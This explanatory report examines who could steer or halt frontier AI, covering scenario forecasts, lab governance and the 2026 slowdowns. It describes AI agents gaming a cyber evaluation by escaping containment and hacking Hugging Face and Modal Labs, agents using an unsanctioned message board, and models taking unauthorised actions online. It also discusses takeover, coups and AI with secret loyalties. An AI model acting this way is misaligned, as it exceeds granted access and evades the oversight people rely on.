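# Who would hold influence over frontier AI in scenarios that avoid catastrophe

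## What it means to hold influence over frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, do nearly all of that work. They depend on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Since 2025, forecasters and strategists have written long accounts of where this work could lead, with dates for the events they describe. Some of these accounts end without disaster, but they differ on whose decisions shape AI development along the way.

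Here, holding influence over frontier AI means being able to change whether, when or how someone trains or uses a frontier system. Those who might hold it include company heads, boards, employees, a president, a committee, two rival governments and a treaty body. In a few accounts, they also include the AI systems themselves.

### Superintelligence and the speed of events

Most of the accounts centre on superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capabilities that occurs because AI systems do the research that builds better AI systems. It measures the speed-up with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that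 a week of research with AI help yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier is about 3 in January 2027 and about 50 that September, when 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 are doing the research. A shortage of compute for experiments keeps it from rising higher.

The authors considered 2027, the year in the title, the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028.

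Faster AI progress shrinks the group of people who can take part in a decision. If algorithmic progress ran at 50 times its ordinary pace, a board that met once a month would face about four years of ordinary progress at each meeting. The public would be even less able to take part. In *AI 2027*, it first learns of Agent-4 from a leaked memo. By then, AI Futures Project writes, OpenBrain's human staff relate to the AI systems roughly as the company's board relates to the company. They keep the formal authority but can barely follow the work. Formal authority alone is therefore not enough to identify who makes the decisions in such a future.

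### Three kinds of catastrophe

"Avoiding catastrophe" can mean avoiding any of three outcomes. In the first, misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over human affairs. In the second, a small group of people uses AI to seize lasting power. In the third, rivalry over AI leads to a major war. A scenario that avoids one of these outcomes can still end in another.

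The gap between the first two matters most for who decides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the danger of a coup exists whether or not engineers learn to give AI the goals they intend. It reasons that even a dictator today needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse, but that AI systems that replace those people and answer to one leader remove the need for their consent. It also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties, which one generation could build into the next, and of a few people having exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy or hacking. It considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely culprits.

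On this argument, successful alignment can make the second catastrophe easier to bring about, because an obedient system is a better tool for a coup than a visibly unreliable one. Kokotajlo made a related point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said a president could hardly use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be as useful in domestic politics as anywhere else.

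Whether the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* avoids catastrophe depends on how catastrophe is defined. In that ending, the American AI systems end up doing what people tell them, and a committee of technology executives and government officials controls them. *Our first project*, AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, describes this outcome as "utopia (sort of)". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview a year later, summarise the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Both descriptions of the slowdown ending are fair, because someone who worries only about misaligned takeover can count it as a success, while someone who worries about rule by a few has good reason not to.

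Barnett and Scher (2025) give the fullest comparison of this kind in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They rate four broad futures on the risks of loss of control, misuse (for example by terrorists who want biological weapons), war and "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck in harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship.

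| Future | Who holds the main decisions | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | States acting together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | The US government | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | Companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states that can disrupt one another | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

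The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who say they prefer the halt, and other analysts would rate some cells differently. Still, none of the four futures is rated safe in every column. A national project scores well on misuse because it keeps the technology away from almost everyone, but this also leaves a great deal of power with one government. Even the halt gets only a middling mark on lock-in.

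### The decisions at stake

The people involved in frontier AI face a fairly short list of choices, though much of the writing on AI speaks of "control" in general. Someone decides whether to start a training run, whether to stop it, whose instructions the system should follow, and whether staff may use the finished model inside the company. That last choice is easy to overlook. During the crisis in *AI 2027*, the worried researchers ask the company to stop using Agent-4 for its own research, and selling the model is not at issue. Release to customers is a separate decision, and competitors can force a company to make it sooner.

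Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, differs from all of these because nobody can take it back. In one story in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, a fictional company called OmniAI publishes the weights of a powerful model with safeguards against malicious retraining. A research collective breaks the safeguards, uncensored copies spread, and neither the company nor any government can recall them. By then, OmniAI has given away its own influence over the model. The think tank also credits open weights with preventing the concentration of power, so it does not treat the story as a simple case against openness.

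People outside the AI companies largely control two more choices: whether to supply the companies with chips and electricity, and whether to permit what they want to do.

### Five forms of influence

The plainest form of influence is making formal decisions. President Trump did this when he signed an executive order that set up a scheme for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. The scheme is voluntary, so each company still decides whether to join. That could change if the government became a shareholder, which senior officials had reportedly discussed.

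A veto is the power to stop something but not to start it. The Obernolte–Trahan AI Act, for example, must pass both chambers of Congress, so either chamber can block it by not acting. A veto over a training run slows AI development, while a veto over a law lets it continue.

Governments and companies can influence frontier AI by controlling the supply of its inputs. The US Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and gives the president authority over the distribution of materials. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), these powers might be enough to bring frontier development under direct government control. Private suppliers also have leverage. The Centre for Future Generations names chip makers and data centre owners among those who could gain power as economies come to rely on AI.

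Control of information determines who can act in time. Under the early-access part of Trump's order, for example, officials who can examine a model before its release do not have to rely on its maker's description. A company that keeps its best system for internal use has the same advantage over everyone else.

The last form of influence is persuasion, often backed by a threat to quit. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They have no legal authority over a training run, but for now their employers need them. That leverage may shrink before employees most want to use it. Forethought argues that AI systems doing the work of humans could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and AI research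 is among the first jobs the companies are trying to automate.

Any of these forms of influence can be used to restrain a rival as well as to steer one's own project, and restraint may matter more. An essay on AI governance from AI Safety Fundamentals, a group that runs introductory courses, explains why. Even if most decision makers choose well, one organisation that misjudges a system, or cuts corners because it expects others to, could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A good outcome needs every capable actor to hold back for as long as the danger lasts. The essay's remedies include slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, deterring reckless deployment, sharing the gains so that falling behind is more acceptable, and finding ways for rivals to assure one another that they are not racing. Reducing the number of actors is the surest way to reduce the number of reckless ones, but the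 essay acknowledges the worry that too much centralisation could lead to authoritarian rule. Much of the disagreement between the accounts comes from different ways of weighing these two risks.

### Predictions, proposals and conditional forecasts

How to interpret a story about who ends up in charge depends on why it was written. *AI 2027* is a forecast scenario, a story with specific dates that describes what its authors think could well happen. They say that they aim for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation." They wrote it one period at a time, then threw the result away and wrote it again. About 25 tabletop exercises (role-played crises) and comments from more than 100 people informed their work.

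The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does not have quite the same standing as the rest. The "race" ending was written first, by following what seemed most plausible at each step. The slowdown ending was written second, by returning to the branching point and looking for the most likely path to humans remaining in control. *AI 2027* says plainly that it does not endorse many of the choices along that path. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a friendly review, considers only the race ending realistic and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. The committee that rules in the slowdown ending is therefore a guess about how humans might keep control, not the main prediction or a recommendation.

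AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation scenario, a story with dates that shows what would follow if people took its advice. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote much of *AI 2027* for readability, uses the phrase "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

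Readers do not always distinguish a forecast from a recommendation. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that people broadly take the 2025 scenario as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and that many read it as a warning about competition with China. This matters because Vice President Vance has said he read the scenario, and a forecast that reaches someone in his position also works as persuasion.

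The Centre for Future Generations offers five scenarios, each with two endings, so that policymakers can test their plans against varied futures. It picked the scenarios partly because they provoke thought, so a scenario's inclusion is little evidence of how likely it is.

Assessing likelihood requires numbers, and the most useful are often conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event given that another occurs. Kokotajlo's interview contains a good example. *AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe. Multiplying the first range by the remaining 85 per cent gives a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. These figures are not enough to calculate how likely it is that governments were in charge,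 given that the world avoided catastrophe, because that also depends on how often the other paths succeed.

### From one company to many states

The smallest group of decision-makers is the one that already decides, the heads, boards and staff of the leading AI companies, some of whom called in 2026 for a way to slow the work down. The group would be similar in scenarios where one company uses its lead time over its nearest rival to make its systems safer. The committee in *AI 2027* also includes government officials, and a single national or international project would put one or more states in charge. Plan A involves two rival governments that check each other's compliance, and a global halt would need a treaty among many governments. States that cannot build frontier AI may still be able to block those that can, through sabotage or by withholding chips.

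This order is based on the number of institutions, not the number of people. An agreement between two governments could depend on two leaders, while a single company with a divided board and a restless staff might need the consent of hundreds of people.

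## Who controls the leading AI companies

In most companies, directors can overrule the chief executive and shareholders can replace the directors. The leading AI developers have changed this arrangement, some to limit the influence of investors and others to keep a founder in charge. No one is publicly known to have used such a changed arrangement to stop a training run against a chief executive's wishes. The nearest test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back five days later.

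### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had a great deal of formal power. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit company that built and sold its models. Microsoft had agreed to invest about $10 billion in cash and computing credits, but it had no seat on the board. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Three departures had reduced the board to six people, so four votes were enough to remove a director. The four votes came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

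The board dismissed Altman at about noon in California on Friday 17 November, with five to ten minutes' notice. It said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, and several senior researchers followed. Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, while executives, including the interim chief executive Mira Murati, pushed for a new board. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

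On Monday 20 November, Microsoft gave Altman and Brockman a new AI research team to run. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay on the board, where Bret Taylor, a former head of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him.

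The board kept its legal authority throughout, and no court or shareholder vote overturned the dismissal, but the board could no longer count on having a company to run. If it had held out, much of the staff might have resumed the same work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so their letter is poor evidence of what they thought about safety.

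Staff might also have responded differently to a board that wanted to stop a dangerous training run. OpenAI's directors had not ordered a halt to anything, and they did not publicly explain at the time why they had fired Altman. Toner did not say until May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had misinformed it about safety processes. Directors who could show employees an alarming test result might have kept more of their support. Altman also made some concessions, staying off the board until March 2024 and accepting an outside investigation, which concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

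### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

After Altman's return, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan under pressure from two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). In October 2025, after a review of more than a year, Jennings accepted a plan that kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

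The foundation owns less than a quarter of the shares, but a special class of stock gives it the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them. The attorneys general also secured 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, has checked OpenAI's record on each. The campaign gives the most weight to a rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt the release of a model.

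The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long.

The committee oversees development as well as deployment and is supposed to have the right to approve the company's safety and security actions. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of those actions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could directly stop a training run, as opposed to a release. The foundation's board could stop one indirectly, by replacing the corporation's directors with people willing to overrule or dismiss Altman.

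In practice the foundation's board would be acting largely against itself, because the campaign Not For Private Gain found that in September 2026 Kolter was the only member who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second such director and had not yet done so. The campaign found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. It also could not establish whether the committee knew of the security failures that preceded an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Part-time directors without their own staff rely mostly on managers for information, which was also Toner's complaint about 2023.

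OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The campaign wants it to confirm that the foundation's voting rights and the committee's contract would survive the sale.

### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation. Unusually, a Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust is intended to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Its disclosed powers also do not include ordering a halt to training. For either, it would have to elect directors willing to act.

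CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. The listing gave public shareholders little power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can decide and Amodei cannot do so alone.

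If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share lapses, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Accounts differ on how firmly the trust controls a majority of Anthropic's board. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that it elects three and nominates the seventh director, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is to sit on it, according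 to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the Head Topics account is right, the trust can rely on only three votes, and its majority would depend on a director the founders had accepted.

The right to elect a majority of directors does not guarantee control if a seat stays empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the listing. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. Three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders remained, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties. For about five months, the trust's directors could have voted together to stop a training run and still lost, unless a conflict of interest had kept Amodei from voting. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

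According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders are to receive shares that let them vote on a few matters but carry no economic rights. If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff a small legal share of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised in 2023 by threatening to quit. He also thinks the trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

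### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its head, Demis Hassabis, has a superior who can stop his projects. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to a board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of shareholder votes together, through shares that carry ten votes each. If they agreed, they could replace directors who refused to stop a training run that Pichai wanted.

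Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder. The board could lawfully tell him to stop a training run, but his shares carry a majority of the votes, so he could replace the directors who did. Outside pressure has had more effect than shareholder campaigns. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who raised the issue at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

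Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in early 2026, and SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public that June. According to The Straits Times, the sale concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven founders. SpaceX's board has the usual legal authority to overrule Musk as chief executive, but he has more power than anyone else over the board members' own positions.

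### Party and state influence on Chinese developers

The Chinese Communist Party and the government can influence DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance even though the companies are not state-owned. Company law requires firms to let party members organise inside them. A state-backed investor holds a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which comes with a board seat. Regulators require safety assessments and registration for many generative AI services offered to the public. Officials can also intervene without holding a stake, as they did in November 2020 when they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. These powers mostly concern ownership, content and public release, and there is no public case of officials halting a frontier training run. A chief executive ordered to halt one would still have little chance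 of resisting the order in court.

### Who could stop a training run

The table covers lawful ways to stop a training run against the chief executive's wishes. It leaves out management's own decisions, such as OpenAI's pause of some training in August 2026.

| Developer | Who could lawfully stop a run | Has anyone done so? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The corporation's board, which the foundation appoints; possibly the Safety and Security Committee | No public case. The committee has delayed models, and the board dismissed Altman in 2023 |
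| Anthropic | A majority of the board, most of whose members the trust elects | No public case |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree | No public case |
| Meta | The board, though Zuckerberg can replace it | No public case |
| xAI | SpaceX's board, over which Musk has great power | No public case |
| Chinese developers | Boards and controlling shareholders; in practice, party and state officials | No public case |

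### Whether the structures bind

OpenAI provides the best evidence that legal structures can restrain a company. Its managers wanted to remove the nonprofit from control, and two public officials made them drop the plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. OpenAI's own *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the company has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

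Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen disagreed, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony seven months later weakens that argument but does not refute it, because the committee delayed models when managers were willing to accept a delay. The board lost in 2023, when the chief executive and almost all the staff resisted it.

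Investors threaten Anthropic's structure less than they threatened OpenAI's in 2023, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Money still limits what the founders and the trust can do. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, these sums would cover the first year's commitments about three times over. Anthropic therefore seems able to afford a halt of a few months, but a halt long enough to hold back its growth could leave it unable to pay for the remaining commitments.

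Competition affects even a company whose founders are secure. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), and will not slow down alone. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make systems safe and not to bend to business pressure. The founders could outvote public shareholders who tried to hold him to that promise. The trust could try to do so through the directors it elects, but its willingness to use them against the founders is untested. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test would come when serving the public became costly.

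Employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to quit, but automation could weaken that threat in future disputes between a board and a chief executive. If AI systems did most of the research, a board could dismiss a popular chief executive and keep the work going, but a chief executive could also ignore the board without the support of hundreds of employees. The outcome would depend largely on who could give the AI systems instructions and who could shut off their access to compute.

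## Who slowed frontier AI development in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their frontier training for days or weeks at a time. The companies made these decisions themselves. Employees, evaluators and politicians pressed for more restraint, and some of them influenced the companies, but no outsider is publicly known to have ordered a company to stop a training run.

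### July: the attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, according to the company's later technical report.

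OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then reviewed the halted jobs one at a time and let some resume under tighter controls. OpenAI's account does not identify who ordered the halt, so the role of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee is unclear. Sam Altman said that the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. He also said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

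On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government with 1,224 signatures, some from senior executives. Nolan reported that the signers wanted the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. They pointed out that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the letter the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

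In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board gave in. In 2026, employees and their employers instead joined in making the same request to a third party. The companies gave up nothing at the time through the letter, and they had a commercial reason to support it. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by continuing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer to slow down together. A government could hold every American developer to the same pace, so no company would lose ground to a domestic rival by agreeing.

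### August: Astra and Anthropic's pause

More incidents soon came to light. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions in all, most by Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

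OpenAI then slowed Astra, a model in development that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own set of rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI made the decision itself, and a White House official told Axios in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

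On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a sum. It estimated that monitoring a model's activity, a continuing expense, requires extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the model uses to run.

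The new monitoring also gave some employees more power over individual runs. It alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff on call can therefore stop a run without waiting for the chief executive or the board, although management wrote the rule and could change it.

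Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some work. It had halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and for several weeks suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the disclosure, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

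Nolan (2026) reported that the training pause followed the incidents of late July. If so, the pause probably overlapped with Anthropic's claim that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI could not have taken an undisclosed pause into account when deciding on its own pause. This makes the prisoner's dilemma harder to escape in practice, because a company cannot match a rival's restraint without knowing about it.

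Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Its managers made a new decision that summer and could have chosen to continue.

### What the outside evaluators could do

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it. According to a summary of the 91-page report by Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on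 the team, about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board (Greenblatt, 2026).

The limit on dates mattered because OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. The public knows this from OpenAI's own technical report, covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood independently described what the agents did during the attack, but outsiders judging whether managers could have prevented it depend largely on what those managers chose to disclose.

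METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. It could not require any company to agree. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR and announced new rules for the outside organisations that test its models, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported. Both companies decided for themselves who came in and on what terms.

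AISI had no power to stop a run either, but its findings seem to have had an effect. Its test of Mythos 5 was one of the incidents that came before Anthropic's pause, and Anthropic could not keep the result private because AISI, a government body, had published it.

Even a veto would help only if evaluators could recognise a dangerous model. In its assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release. An outside auditor using the earlier tests might well have approved the same models.

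### September: calls for a slower pace

After a delay of weeks, OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after giving the model its Critical rating. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

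Mark Zuckerberg was less receptive. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and gave the example of Meta delaying one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In his view, each company can judge for itself when to wait. Amodei's second proposal would be hard to carry out without Meta, since the other companies would lose ground to a competitor with ample money and compute.

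Evaluators working inside a company could learn about a problem during a run, whereas METR and Redwood arrived after the attack. But they would still need the company's permission to be there, and a company that promises access on its own can withdraw that promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Later that month, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. During the pause, OpenAI tightened security and fixed flaws that teams of agents had exposed by attacking its defences. Training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training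 after security overhaul* (2026).

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood published a pilot review that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI did not need their approval to resume training.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September relayed by Reuters. The information that led to the decision came from OpenAI's own staff.

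### The White House Accord and its auditors

President Trump brought AI executives to the White House on 29 September to sign a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
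- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of independent directors that oversees the auditors' reports and the response to them

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the Accord with Trump's June order, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. In September, Trump endorsed what he called "self-policing".

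In *Incumbent Advantage*, the newsletter AI Central argued that the companies had promised less than they had been publicly requesting that month, and that every frontier developer among them already had safety teams, external evaluations and board oversight. It also suspected a commercial motive. The Accord says its measures may eventually make sense as law, and AI Central thinks the signatories were writing rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

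A simpler explanation for the weak wording is that Trump opposed regulation that might "stifle" AI, so a voluntary text may have been the most he would sign. Both explanations could be true, and the Accord is not a strong constraint under either.

The companies and the government added deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. The White House statement did not name any auditors.

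Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Avani Desai's firm sells AI assurance services, so it would benefit from strict requirements for accredited auditors, but the question is fair because the Accord sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

An auditor under the Accord could report that a company's controls had failed, but could not order the company to stop training. Its managers or directors would make that decision, so a critical audit would probably have less effect at a company whose founder controls the board, such as Meta.

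### Regulators, senators and the Super Intelligence Force

Federal investigators have stronger powers to obtain information. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, said it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents. According to AI Central, the commission planned to issue formal demands for information and to compel testimony from METR and from executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

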